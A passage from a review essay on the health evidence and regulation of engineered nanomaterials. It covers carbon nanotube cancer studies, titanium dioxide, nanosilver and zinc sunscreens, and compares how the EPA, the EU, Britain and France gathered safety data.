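| 20 | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 5 of 100 |
| 200 | 8 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 87 of 100 |
| 2,000 | 11 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 97 of 100 |

The increase in cancer was statistically significant in males at 200 micrograms and above, and in females at 2,000. Exposed rats lived as long as unexposed rats, so a study that counted only deaths would have missed the effect. The lowest concentration that clearly caused cancer was 200 times NIOSH's recommended limit, but only one twenty-fifth of what the graphite standard would have allowed. This comparison ignores differences between rats and people, but it suggests that the missing data mattered in practice.

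None of the rats developed pleural mesothelioma. This offers limited reassurance, because rodents that inhale asbestos also develop few pleural tumours, as *Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma* points out. Hojo, Maeno and colleagues (2022), in *Two-year intermittent exposure of a multiwalled carbon nanotube by intratracheal instillation*, found both lung tumours and pleural mesotheliomas in rats after repeatedly putting nanotubes into their windpipes for two years. Results from this method, called instillation, do not translate directly into a concentration in air. Kasai and Fukushima (2023), in *Exposure of Rats to Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes*, found that rats cleared about half of the inhaled fibres within a day and the rest only very slowly, which makes the amount left in the lung a better basis for comparison. Maeno, Hojo and colleagues used that measure to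 compare instillation with inhalation in *Dose–Response Relationships for Lung Tumor and Pleural Mesothelioma Induction* (August 2026).

### Three nanotubes standing in for all the others

By 2025, only four published carbon nanotube inhalation studies of 90 days or longer met OECD standards. Rasmussen and colleagues list the four, which cover three very different products.

| Nanotube | Length | Width | Form | Qualifying studies |
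|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baytubes | 0.2–0.3 micrometres | 10 nanometres | Highly tangled | One of 90 days |
| Nanocyl NC 7000 | 0.1–10 micrometres | 5–15 nanometres | Clumped | One of 90 days |
| MWCNT-7 | 5.7 micrometres on average | 91 nanometres on average | Mostly single, stiff fibres | One of 90 days, one of two years |

Toxicologists want to estimate the danger of an untested nanotube from tested ones that resemble it. This is hardly possible with three tested products, because purity, surface charge, coatings, defects and leftover metal may all matter, as well as size and stiffness. None of the three had a chemically modified surface, although companies sell nanotubes with one.

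In 2022, the US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a company's plan to use new multi-walled nanotubes in electric vehicle batteries. The nanotubes improve the batteries' performance, but cutting the coated sheets that go inside the batteries can raise dust. The EPA had no suitable inhalation study of the product, so it assumed the nanotubes were as carcinogenic as MWCNT-7. On that assumption, it estimated 2.0 to 6.8 additional cancers per million people, above its threshold of one per million. It allowed the nanotubes but required manufacturers to make the batteries in enclosed processes that released no nanotubes into the workplace air, and it set strict rules for protective equipment.

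Rasmussen and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the product was MWCNT-7, because the company makes its own nanotubes. Outsiders cannot check how similar the two are, because the company kept its product's properties confidential. MWCNT-7 is the most potent nanotube tested in a 90-day inhalation study.

If cancer risk rises in proportion to potency, even the EPA's higher estimate, 6.8 per million, would fall just under the threshold for a nanotube one-seventh as potent as MWCNT-7 at the same exposure. A single good study might therefore change the decision. If the product resembled Baytubes, the manufacturers may be paying to enclose production lines that ordinary ventilation would have made safe enough.

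The same ignorance can make rules too lax. An employer who treats all nanotubes as graphite puts workers who handle something like MWCNT-7 in serious danger. Without data on a particular material, a regulator has to base its rule on data from another. If that other material is harmless, the rule will leave some workers unprotected, and if it is the most dangerous one, some companies will pay for protection nobody needs. A single rule for a varied group of materials will usually have both effects.

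The argument that the American rules are too strict comes largely from Phil Sayre, a co-author of the review by Rasmussen and colleagues. He worked on nanomaterials at the EPA and now advises companies on getting them approved, so he has a professional interest in the question. In *Don't sweat the small stuff* (Fadeel and Sayre, 2023), a published conversation, he argues that better studies would let regulators relax the controls on the less potent nanotubes, which would make batteries cheaper. Bengt Fadeel, a toxicologist, adds that the body can break down some nanotubes, unlike asbestos, and that regulators should not ban them all because of a few. Sayre also recalls that people promised regulators data 10 to 15 years earlier and delivered almost none.

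The EPA's caution still seems reasonable, because under a rule that is too lax, workers may develop cancer decades after anyone could have prevented it. If the rule is too strict, companies waste money on equipment until a later study justifies relaxing it. But they have to pay for that equipment at every factory, while a company would pay for a study only once.

A company has two reasons not to pay for that study. Rasmussen and colleagues report that many companies consider a 90-day test unaffordable, and if the results became public, rivals with similar nanotubes could use them too. Sayre suggests that companies share the cost in consortia and that agencies publish trends from the confidential studies they already hold. This seems better than waiting for universities to do the work, which Fadeel doubts is their job.

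The lack of test data also affects how waste is handled. Rasmussen and colleagues found no nanotube for which anyone had published the basic set of OECD-standard tests on fish, aquatic invertebrates and algae. Almost all the EPA decisions on nanotubes that they examined therefore forbid any release into American waters, so battery makers have to burn or bury their waste without knowing whether it is harmful.

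### Sunscreen, food and silver

The findings on sunscreen were among the more reassuring. People had worried that nanoscale titanium dioxide and zinc oxide would pass through the skin into the blood. Rasmussen and colleagues report that in tests of sunscreens on living skin, the particles stayed in the stratum corneum, the outer layer of dead cells, and reached the blood or organs only in exceptional cases.

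An Australian trial detected a little zinc from sunscreen in volunteers' blood. Brian Gulson and colleagues (2010) had the volunteers wear sunscreen on a beach for five days. Its zinc was highly enriched in one stable isotope, zinc-68, so the researchers could tell it from the zinc already in the blood. The amount they detected was about a thousandth of the zinc normally present. The method could not distinguish whole particles from zinc that had dissolved first. Either way the amount was tiny, and skipping sunscreen carries a known cancer risk. The finding applies to intact skin and does not cover sprays, which people can inhale.

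The findings on titanium dioxide in food were less reassuring. Manufacturers used it, under the code E171, to whiten sweets, chewing gum and sauces. Up to half of its particles, by number, may be smaller than 100 nanometres. In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) saw no cause for alarm in the available data. In May 2021, after reviewing thousands of newer studies, it concluded that it could no longer consider E171 safe. The gut absorbs very little of the additive, but what enters the body may build up, and some experiments had found broken DNA strands and damaged chromosomes. EFSA could not identify a particle size below which the damage began, or a safe daily intake. The European Union banned E171 from food in 2022, with a six-month transition that ended in August.

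EFSA had concluded that it could not rule out DNA damage from E171, and European law requires additives to be shown to be safe. It had not found that E171 causes cancer in people. Health Canada, however, found no conclusive evidence of harm in 2022, and the joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies kept its favourable assessment in 2023. Part of the disagreement is about which experiments are relevant to food. Many used purer nanoparticles than food contains, or broke up the clumps with ultrasound, so the material they tested differed from what people eat. Most foods can do without the whitener, so the ban sacrifices little even if the concern eventually proves unfounded.

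A separate dispute was over whether inhaling titanium dioxide powder causes cancer. The EU decided in 2019 to classify certain powders as suspected of causing cancer by inhalation. It relied heavily on a 1995 experiment by Heinrich and colleagues, in which about a third of the rats that breathed very fine titanium dioxide for two years developed lung tumours. The rats had inhaled a great deal of it. When dust fills a rat's macrophages, a state toxicologists call overload, the lung stops clearing itself and tumours may follow. Almost any insoluble dust might have the same effect at such a dose, in which case the tumours would be poor evidence that titanium dioxide itself causes cancer.

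The court case was about how to calculate the overload. The EU's expert committee had converted the weight of dust in the lungs into a volume by using the density of solid titanium dioxide. But the particles had formed clumps, which take up more room because there are gaps between the particles. If 60 per cent of a clump is empty space, the same weight fills two and a half times the volume. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022 because the committee had not accounted for this. In August 2025 the Court of Justice rejected the appeals by France and the European Commission. The rulings were about whether the committee had assessed the study properly. They did not establish that the powder was safe, and they did not affect the ban on E171 in food.

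Silver particles slowly dissolve in the presence of oxygen, and the dissolved silver kills microbes. To test whether the particles themselves were also toxic, Xiu and colleagues at Rice University (2012) exposed bacteria to them without oxygen, so that the particles could not dissolve. The particles did no harm. With oxygen, their toxicity matched the amount of dissolved silver. For these bacteria at least, the harm came from the dissolved silver, a poison that chemists already understood.

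Benn and Westerhoff (2008) found that some brands of socks containing silver lost nearly all of it within four washes, while others lost none. When Kaegi and colleagues (2011) added silver particles to a pilot sewage plant in Switzerland, most of the silver soon turned into silver sulphide, which barely dissolves and is much less toxic. The useful bacteria in the plant therefore face less danger than the amount of silver alone would suggest. However, most of the sulphide ends up in sludge, which some countries spread on fields.

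Workers who handle the powder face a different exposure. Rats that breathed silver nanoparticles for 90 days developed lung inflammation and liver changes. In a 2021 bulletin, NIOSH recommended an exposure limit of 0.9 micrograms per cubic metre for nanoscale silver, about a tenth of its limit for silver in general. Lawyers also argued over silver in textiles, in cases that were more about regulators' duties than toxicology.

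### Did small size create new kinds of harm?

In their 2013 article *Nanotoxicity: challenging the myth of nano-specific toxicity*, Ken Donaldson and Craig Poland, who had done some of the most alarming work on nanotubes, argued that nanomaterials posed no special kind of danger. They found no evidence that hazard rises sharply when a particle shrinks below 100 nanometres. Older research on ordinary dusts and fibres had already identified the features that make nanoparticles harmful, such as shape, charge, solubility, contaminants and the ability to move out of the lung. Rasmussen and colleagues cite this view alongside Krug's similar one.

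The cases above mostly support them. Long nanotubes behave like other long, durable fibres, silver particles poison bacteria by dissolving, and the tumours from titanium dioxide may have resulted from too much dust of any kind. Smaller particles often do more damage per milligram, but their extra surface area may account for that.

Some toxicologists disagree about whether the smallest particles have new kinds of effects. Rasmussen and colleagues accept that effects unique to the nanoscale may occur near the bottom of the size range, and they stress that certain nanoparticles cross barriers in the body that stop larger ones. Donaldson and Poland would reply that toxicologists already knew of particles that move around the body. The disagreement is partly about whether a large increase in a known effect counts as a new one. That distinction matters to a laboratory deciding what to test first,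 though it makes no difference to a patient.

If Donaldson and Poland are broadly right, the long delay in the nanotube research is harder to excuse. Toxicologists had known since the 1970s that long, durable fibres cause mesothelioma, and they could have started testing the stiffest nanotubes as soon as companies began to make them. Funders could have used that knowledge to choose which experiments to pay for. The experiments would still have been necessary, because nobody could know without testing whether nanotubes would float, settle and last in the lung as asbestos does.

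### Reports of injured people

A few reports describe people whom nanomaterials may have injured, but each case could have another explanation. In March 2006, around 100 people in Germany had trouble breathing after using a bathroom and glass sealant called Magic Nano, and several went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. Newspapers treated it as the first nanotechnology health scare. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment later established that the spray contained no nanoparticles. The more likely cause was a fine mist of the sealant's ordinary ingredients.

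The most serious report came from China. Song and colleagues (2009) described seven women who fell ill after 5 to 13 months of spraying a plastic coating in a small workshop. All had fluid around their lungs and scarring inside them, and two died. The doctors found particles about 30 nanometres wide in the fluid and in lung cells, and suggested that they were linked to the illness. But the women had also breathed fumes from the heated plastic. The room had no windows, its ventilation had broken down, and the women wore cotton masks only some of the time. Better ventilation would have protected them from both the particles and the fumes. Nobody measured the air while they worked. The particles may have contributed to the illness, but finding them in the lungs does not show how much of the harm came from them and how much from the fumes.

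Two cases involving nickel are firmer. Phillips and colleagues (2010) described a man who died 13 days after inhaling nickel while he sprayed molten metal onto machine parts. He had nickel particles less than 25 nanometres wide in his lungs. The cause is fairly clear, but the particles were fumes from the spraying, not an engineered nanomaterial. Journeay and Goldman (2014) reported on a chemist who weighed out nickel nanopowder on an open bench. She developed a blocked nose and a flushed face, and her skin began to react to her earrings and belt buckle. Nickel allergy is common and well understood, and an engineered powder probably caused it in this case.

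### What the absence of a known disaster proves

No nanomaterial is known to have injured people on anything like the scale of asbestos. In 2013 NIOSH knew of no reports of illness among workers who made or used carbon nanotubes, and in 2016 Kasai and colleagues found no published cases among workers or consumers.

The record makes some kinds of harm, such as widespread acute poisoning, very unlikely. Very large numbers of people have used sunscreens, cosmetics and treated textiles for two decades or more. If ordinary use caused severe illness within days or weeks, doctors would almost certainly have noticed, as they noticed the Magic Nano cases within days.

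It provides far less evidence about slow diseases. Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after first exposure to asbestos. If nanotubes act on a similar schedule, a worker who started handling them in 2006 reached the 20-year mark only in 2026, and most exposed workers started later.

Small study sizes also limit the evidence. If nobody in a group of n people develops a disease, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true risk is below about 3/n. If 1,000 nanotube workers never developed mesothelioma, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To rule out the EPA's higher estimate of 6.8 cancers per million, a study would have to follow about 440,000 people and find no cases. The EPA was regulating a risk so small that no study of battery workers could detect it. A much larger risk could also go undetected for years, especially for lung cancer, because smoking causes so many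 cases that a few more would not stand out.

Researchers can look for earlier signs of harm instead. Beard and colleagues (2018) examined 108 workers at American sites that made or used carbon nanotubes and nanofibres. Those with higher exposure tended to have more markers of inflammation and scarring in their blood and sputum. The workers were not ill, and it is unclear whether such markers predict disease. Since each worker was examined only once, the study also cannot establish whether the exposure or the markers came first. But scarring was the most consistent long-term effect in the animal studies, so the result is a reason to keep monitoring these workers.

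That depends on records. NIOSH recommended medical screening for nanotube workers in 2013, but a lung scan is hard to interpret unless the employer recorded which material the worker handled, in what form and for how long. Labels and safety sheets often listed only "carbon" or "graphite", although ten years of working with tangled nanotubes may carry a very different risk from ten years with MWCNT-7. If a factory did not record which of the two it was using in 2010, an epidemiologist in 2040 probably won't be able to find out.

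## What did regulators do without the data?

While toxicologists worked on these studies, regulators had to decide what companies could sell and what they had to disclose. Their decisions depended largely on whether the law required companies or the government to produce the evidence.

### Who had to produce the evidence

The main American law was the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which covers most industrial chemicals but not food, drugs, cosmetics or pesticides. The EPA had to show two things before it could make a company test a chemical already on the market. Existing data had to be inadequate, and either the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or large quantities were reaching people or the environment. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA needed a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting a risk. For many nanomaterials the EPA had neither toxicity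 results nor production figures, so it lacked the evidence it needed to require testing.

In 2010 an AOL News series accused the US government of neglecting the dangers of nanoparticles. *Settling into the midstream* (Bosso 2016) recounts the reply from the office that coordinated the NNI, which argued that the "essentially theoretical risk" identified so far should be balanced against better products, growth and jobs. The office was not interpreting TSCA, but under that law the EPA could not order tests for a risk that was only theoretical, even though tests were needed to show whether the risk was real. Bosso points out that people had made the office's argument about pesticides in 1947 and about industrial chemicals in 1976.

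The EPA had more power over new chemicals. A company had to notify it 90 days before starting production, and if there was too little information to judge a possible risk, the EPA could restrict the chemical until the company supplied more. But the company only had to send data it already had, and most notices for ordinary chemicals contained no toxicity tests.

The European Union shifted the burden of proof to companies. REACH, its chemicals law, came into force in 2007 with the rule "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data before selling it. But REACH requires less testing at lower tonnages. It normally requires a 90-day animal study, which few nanotubes have had, only from 100 tonnes a year.

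*Metadata Stewardship in Nanosafety Research* points out that legislators wrote both laws before nanotechnology was widespread, and that neither law distinguished a nanomaterial from the same chemical in a coarser form. A European company could therefore register a substance with data on the coarse powder and sell the fine powder too.

Some authorities considered the existing laws adequate. *Nanosystems in Cosmetic Products* quotes the US Food and Drug Administration calling its framework "sufficiently robust and flexible" for nanomaterials. But in Britain, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution concluded in November 2008 that nanomaterials were developing too fast for existing testing and regulation to control, as quoted by InsureReinsure, a law firm's blog. In reply, the UK Government (2009) listed laws on biocides, cosmetics, medicines, food and consumer goods that already required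 products to be safe, but conceded that the tools for monitoring manufactured nanoparticles in the environment did not yet exist. Such laws are hard to enforce if nobody can tell which products are unsafe.

### The proposal for a moratorium

The most drastic proposal came in 2003, when the ETC Group, a campaign organisation based in Canada, called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its demand, quoted by Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues in *From Bio to Nano*, also included a worldwide review of the technology's social and economic effects and its risks to health and the environment. No government imposed the moratorium.

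The British dispute over genetically modified crops, which Kearnes and colleagues studied, helps explain why the ETC Group wanted such a broad review. Regulators had assessed those crops one at a time, and only for direct risks. Many people also objected to corporate control of food and to losing the choice of what to eat. The official process had no way to consider these objections, so they became arguments about safety, which the safety committee could not resolve.

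Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, rejects both a moratorium and the industry view that there was no basis for regulation. He argues that the credible risk from most nanotechnology products was too small to justify a blanket ban, and that scientists could not evaluate the products in a reasonable time. The second point seems decisive, because if thorough testing would have taken 34 to 53 years, as Choi and colleagues estimated, a ban that lasted until companies proved their products safe could have kept zinc oxide sunscreens off the market for decades. Dana instead proposed a "precautionary-study principle", under which companies would have to investigate a product's risks before selling it and keep studying them afterwards, but would not have to prove the product safe first.

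A moratorium would, however, have given companies a strong reason to pay for tests, which the measures that governments tried first did not.

### Voluntary reporting in Britain

Britain's environment department, Defra, opened a two-year voluntary reporting scheme in September 2006. It asked companies and researchers to share what they knew about their engineered nanomaterials so officials could judge which controls were necessary. Defra (2009) reports that it sent the proposal to more than 120 organisations and received 37 replies. The Royal Society supported the scheme on condition that it did not delay research, and advised the government to make reporting compulsory promptly if few companies took part.

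Few companies or universities submitted data to Defra's Voluntary Reporting Scheme. *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007) reports nine submissions in the first year, seven from industry and two from universities. An advisory committee blamed the guidance documents, and Defra began revising them. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) reports that the total was still nine the following May, and that Defra was paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies in the field. By the end of that year the scheme had received 11 submissions. The clearer guidance had made little difference, and Britain did not make reporting compulsory.

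### Voluntary reporting in the United States

The American scheme did better but had the same weakness. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) describes two parts. In the basic programme, companies would send existing information on their materials within six months of the January 2008 launch. In the in-depth programme, they would pay for new tests on a few representative materials.

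The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials. Most described their materials' properties, uses and handling, but very few sent studies of toxicity or of what happens to the materials in the environment. Companies could mark information as confidential, and two participants kept even their names secret.

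Only four companies offered to take part in new testing, and all four made carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles. BASF, Dow and DuPont had joined the basic programme but did not offer to take part in the testing. The EPA concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

To find out what was missing, the EPA compared the submissions with the website Nanowerk's catalogue of nanomaterials and the Wilson Center's product inventory. It identified 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of them and included reports of commercial production for only 15. When the EPA counted each size or form as a separate material, about 90 per cent seemed to be missing.

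The 90 per cent figure is rough because Nanowerk's catalogue included foreign suppliers and did not separate research samples from commercial goods, while the Wilson Center's list included cosmetics and other products that TSCA does not cover. The lack of toxicity studies and the four offers of testing are better evidence that the scheme failed to fill the gap, because they do not depend on this comparison.

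The EPA nevertheless called the programme successful. It had learned how companies handled their materials and found several that should have notified it about nanotubes or fullerenes before making them. Schmidt quotes Jim Willis, who directed the EPA's chemical control division, calling the response "pretty good" for a volunteer programme, though his staff had mixed feelings about the results.

Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) quotes Richard Denison's charge that the EPA had "squandered precious time". Denison had sat on the committee that advised the agency in 2005 to start writing compulsory rules while it ran a voluntary programme. The EPA took more than two years to launch the programme and did not propose the rules. The programme itself produced some useful information and did little harm, but the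 decision to wait for its results before starting on the rules was harmful.

### Why companies did not volunteer

Testing costs money, and a company that reports on its materials may reveal something to competitors. Dana adds that under American liability law, a company can be worse off for having studied its products' risks. If nanoparticles cause a disease that appears decades later, patients may never trace it to a particular product. A study by the manufacturer could help them do so and also prove that the company knew of the danger.

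As an invented example, suppose a product will cause $100 million of harm, and injured customers have a 5 per cent chance of proving the cause without the company's research and a 50 per cent chance with it. The company expects to pay $5 million in damages if it doesn't do the research, and $50 million plus the cost of the research if it does. Skipping the research therefore saves the company money, unless the research would allow it to make the product safer or courts hold it responsible for dangers it should have discovered.

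Dana therefore proposed protecting companies from lawsuits over a failure to test if they tested and monitored their products under government supervision and published the important results. Patients could still sue a company that knew of a danger and ignored it. He admitted that recruiting the first companies would be hard and that regulators might struggle to judge whether a company had done enough. His model describes a plausible incentive and does not measure how many companies acted on it. But it fits the EPA's experience that companies were much more willing to describe their materials than to test them.

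### A company's framework and a city's ordinance

In June 2007, DuPont and Environmental Defense published their own voluntary procedure, the Nano Risk Framework. A company would describe a material and its uses, follow it from production to disposal, evaluate the risks, choose controls, record its decision, and review it as new information arrived. Where data were missing, the company would use reasonable worst-case assumptions until it had better information. DuPont tried the procedure on a form of titanium dioxide, carbon nanotubes, and iron particles for cleaning groundwater.

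Trade unions and campaign groups, including the ETC Group, had rejected the draft that April. They argued that a voluntary code written partly by a manufacturer would delay proper regulation. Unlike the EPA's reporting form, the framework required companies that used it to deal openly with missing data. This could improve a careful company's practice, but since nobody had to use the framework or send the results to a regulator, careless companies could avoid disclosing anything.

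Berkeley, California, took the opposite approach. In December 2006 it required businesses that made or used engineered nanoparticles to disclose what they knew about their toxicity and explain how they would handle and dispose of them safely. Unlike the city's rules for other hazardous substances, the ordinance set no minimum quantity. It showed that a government could require disclosure without first proving a risk. But its reach was small because the city had no authority over the two main research sites nearby, a state university and a federal laboratory. It also required only existing knowledge, which was very limited for many materials.

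### New chemical or old one?

In the rest of the United States, the outcome often depended on whether a nanomaterial was a "new" chemical. The EPA decided this by molecular identity, meaning the kinds of atoms in a substance and how they are joined. In January 2008 it confirmed that particle size alone did not make a chemical new. Particles of one crystal form of titanium dioxide, 10 and 20 nanometres wide, counted as the same chemical as the coarse powder already on its list, so a company could start making them without notifying the agency. The EPA did not treat carbon nanotubes as the same chemical as graphite, because their atoms are arranged differently. Some manufacturers had not realised this, so the agency published a notice in October 2008 to make it clear.

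The policy ignored the feature that made these materials worth selling. *Regulating nanomaterials to life, not death* (Denison, 2011) says that industry had pushed hard for the policy, and that it was a mistake because it removed the EPA's only real chance to review many nanomaterials before they went on sale. The agency said it was restating its long-standing reading of the law.

For chemicals that did count as new, the EPA acted case by case. Between January 2005 and the end of 2008, it received more than 50 notices for nanomaterials. It allowed limited production of some under orders that restricted their uses, required gloves and respirators, or limited releases into the environment. It sometimes required tests as well. Each order bound only the company that had sent the notice. To cover other companies, the EPA could add a "significant new use rule", which requires them to notify it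 before using the chemical outside the same limits. According to R&D World, the EPA issued the first two such rules specifically for nanomaterials in late 2008, for particles with a silicon-based coating.

These orders put enforceable controls on some materials years before the science was complete. The EPA followed the same method in 2022 for nanotubes used in electric vehicle batteries. The method's weakness is that each review covers only one product. A former chairman of the British committee on genetically modified crops described the same difficulty to Kearnes and colleagues. One insect-resistant crop on a few farms might do little harm, but nobody was responsible for working out what would happen if every farmer grew it. Similarly, several factories might each release an acceptable amount of a nanomaterial into the same river.

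### Eleven years to a reporting rule

After the voluntary programme, the EPA drafted compulsory measures for existing chemicals. By early 2011 the White House budget office was reviewing three proposals: a reporting rule, a new-use rule to make up for part of the molecular identity policy, and a testing rule for certain nanomaterials.

That January the NanoBusiness Alliance listed the proposals in a letter to the chairman of the House oversight committee, who had asked industry which regulations threatened jobs. The Alliance objected to the cost and said the EPA might raise "unnecessary public alarms" by describing nanomaterials in unfounded and inconsistent ways. Denison replied that none of the proposals would restrict the production or use of any nanomaterial. He also quoted the NNI's own draft research strategy, which called the lack of information on production and use a critical gap.

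The objection about alarm has some merit, because the public may take a special rule as a sign that everything it covers is dangerous. But secrecy can also cause alarm, and companies can lose business when data are lacking. In R&D World, David Hobson of the testing firm nanoTox warned that regulators without a company's own data might apply worst-case assumptions to a whole class of materials, including safe ones. He also cited an American insurer's announcement that it would not cover nanotubes. Hobson's firm sold safety assessments, so it stood to gain from his warning, but the EPA later did make a worst-case assumption about the battery nanotubes.

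Only the reporting rule took effect. The EPA proposed it in 2015 and completed it in January 2017, 11 years after its advisers had recommended compulsory reporting. *U.S. Federal Agency Interests and Key Considerations for New Approach Methodologies* lists what companies had to report: the chemical's identity, production volume, methods of manufacture and processing, exposure and releases, and any existing data on health and the environment. They had to report once on materials they had made or processed in the previous three years, and to report new forms in advance. The rule required no testing, and it exempted companies with annual sales below $11 million, although many nanomaterial makers were small.

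### Nanosilver in court

Silver sold to kill microbes came under American pesticide law, which requires approval before sale. The EPA may approve a new pesticide conditionally, before the company has produced all the required data, if the agency finds that using the product in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest. The EPA approved two nanosilver products this way, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged both approvals in court.

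The first was a silver treatment for textiles from the Swiss company HeiQ, approved in December 2011. The EPA had estimated how much silver a small child might take in by touching and chewing treated cloth. It then calculated the margin of exposure, the dose that caused no harm in animals divided by the dose expected in the child. Under the EPA's rule, a margin of 1,000 or less was a cause for concern. For one type of treated cloth the margin was exactly 1,000, but the EPA found no concern. In November 2013 a federal appeals court set aside that part of the decision. The court rejected the other argument from the group that brought the case, that the EPA should have based its estimate on infants rather than three-year-olds.

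The second was an additive for plastics and textiles from the American company Nanosilva, which the EPA approved in 2015. The EPA reasoned that the additive contained less silver than older products and would therefore reduce the total silver entering the environment. That would be true only if manufacturers switched to it from the older products and did not also add it to many new goods. In May 2017 the same court found no evidence for these assumptions and cancelled the approval.

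Neither ruling established that nanosilver was harmful. The court required the EPA to follow its own threshold and support its claims about the market, which is reasonable even when the toxicology is incomplete. Conditional approval is also sensible in principle, because it lets a company sell a product while requiring it to produce the missing data. But the 2017 cancellation removed the company's right to sell, and therefore its main reason to finish the tests.

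### How a definition decides who must report

A reporting law needs a definition, and small differences in wording can include or exclude whole industries. Rasmussen and colleagues note that the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration decided early on not to define "nanomaterial". The EPA's 2017 rule instead describes the substances that companies have to report. The European Commission recommended a general definition in 2011 and revised it in 2022. The revision kept the main threshold, that at least half of the particles must be nanoscale, but limited the definition to solid particles and removed an option to lower the threshold over health or environmental concerns.

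| Rule | What it covers | Who must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU cosmetics law, 2009 | Deliberately made materials of 1 to 100 nanometres that do not dissolve or that persist in the body | Companies selling the cosmetics |
| French register, 2012 | Deliberately made materials with at least 50% of particles, by number, at the nanoscale | Anyone making, importing or distributing 100 grams a year |
| EPA reporting rule, 2017 | Materials with at least 1% of particles, by weight, at the nanoscale and with new properties due to their size | Makers and processors, except small companies |
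| REACH rules on nanoforms, 2020 | Materials with at least 50% of particles, by number, at the nanoscale | Makers and importers of a tonne of the substance a year |

A powder with 40 particles 50 nanometres wide for every 60 that are 200 nanometres wide would fall outside the European definition, because only 40 per cent of its particles are nanoscale. Each larger particle weighs 64 times as much as a smaller one, so the nanoscale particles make up about 1.03 per cent of the weight. That is just enough for the EPA's rule, provided the powder also has new properties because of its size. If the powder had 20 more small particles for every 60 large ones, half its particles would be nanoscale and it would meet the European definition too.

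Clumps cause a similar problem. Some definitions ignore them, some count each clump as one particle, and others count every particle inside it. If particles 20 nanometres wide have all joined into clumps 500 nanometres wide, the powder is a nanomaterial only under the last method. The European definition uses that method, so it covers many old industrial powders that nobody had marketed as nanotechnology.

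A broad definition gives regulators more information but may make unusual materials hard to find among familiar ones. A narrow definition saves work but lets companies avoid reporting by making slightly larger particles. The EPA's requirement that a material have new properties seems closer to the real concern, but it leaves companies to judge whether their materials qualify.

### Labels, registers and registrations in Europe

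Since July 2013, the EU's 2009 cosmetics law has required manufacturers to put the word "nano" in brackets after the name of each nanoscale ingredient, and to notify the European Commission of many products that contain them six months before selling them. A buyer can learn from the label that the material is present, but not how much there is or whether it is safe. The Commission was supposed to publish a catalogue of these ingredients by January 2014 but published it in 2017. The notifications did allow the EU's scientific committee to examine particular ingredients. In 2024 the EU banned several nanoscale ingredients, including forms of copper, silver, gold and platinum, and shops had until November 2025 to stop selling cosmetics that contained them.

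France was much faster. *National Survey of Workplaces Handling and Manufacturing Nanomaterials* dates the country's compulsory register to 2012 and gives the reporting threshold as 100 grams a year, compared with one tonne under REACH. Companies filed their first declarations in 2013, covering about 500,000 tonnes. Most of this was carbon black and silica, which industry had used for decades. The French authorities learn from the register who makes or imports which nanomaterials, in what quantity and for which uses, but it does not require companies to run toxicity tests.

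REACH could require tests, but its nanomaterial rules came late. The Commission amended the law in December 2018, and from January 2020 companies had to describe and supply data on each nanoscale version, or nanoform, of a substance. They may group similar nanoforms if they can justify using the same data for all of them.

The Nanotechnology Industries Association (NIA) reports that the European Chemicals Agency had received 86 submissions, covering 34 substances, by the January deadline, and 19 more soon afterwards. Market estimates had suggested between 200 and 2,000 substances. Forty-five per cent of the submissions failed the completeness check, some because of administrative errors and others because the company had not justified its groups of nanoforms.

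Industry complained that the agency had published its guidance only in November, less than two months before the deadline. The late guidance is a fair explanation for some of the failed submissions, but it explains the low number of substances less well, since companies had known about the coming requirement for more than a year. Some of the missing substances may have been below the one-tonne limit, and the market estimates may have been too high.

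### What the measures produced

The table compares the main measures by the time they took and the information they brought in.

| Measure | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British voluntary scheme | 2 years (2006–2008) | 11 submissions |
| EPA voluntary programme | 3½ years from the first public meeting to the interim report | Information on 123 materials, with very few toxicity studies |
| EPA orders on new chemicals | Usually months for each notice | Controls on exposure and some new tests |
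| EPA reporting rule | 11 years from advice to final rule | Existing information on production, exposure and safety |
| EU cosmetics law | 8 years from adoption to catalogue | A list of ingredients, safety reviews and some bans |
| French register | About 1 year from decree to first declarations | Yearly data on quantities and uses |
| REACH rules on nanoforms | 13 years after REACH came into force | Data on 34 substances by the deadline, much of it incomplete |

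The quickest results came when governments required companies to report facts they already had. Manufacturers know how many tonnes of a powder they sell, and France needed only a decree and a low reporting threshold to collect those figures. If a register like France's had existed in 2006, toxicologists could have chosen which materials to test based on how much of each was in use, and epidemiologists would now have better records of who might have been exposed.

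New toxicity tests took longer and came mainly where a regulator could withhold permission to sell. The EPA had that power over new chemicals, and the EU had it under REACH, but both lost years deciding whether it covered nanoscale versions of existing chemicals. The voluntary schemes and registers gave companies little reason to pay for studies they did not want.

### Changes since 2016

Bosso expected no fundamental reform of the American system without a crisis. Weeks after the journal accepted his article in May 2016, Congress amended TSCA with support from both parties and without any nanotechnology disaster. The EPA can now order tests in some circumstances without first finding that a chemical may be dangerous, and it must rule on the risk of each new chemical before a company may start making it. This removed much of the old problem of needing evidence of risk to order the tests that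 would provide it, but the EPA still has to choose which tests to demand and needs staff to review the results.

The agency also continues to regulate individual materials. NIA reports that a final new-use rule covers graphene nanoplatelets, which are tiny flakes of carbon. Companies must give 90 days' notice before making or processing them for a use the rule designates as new.

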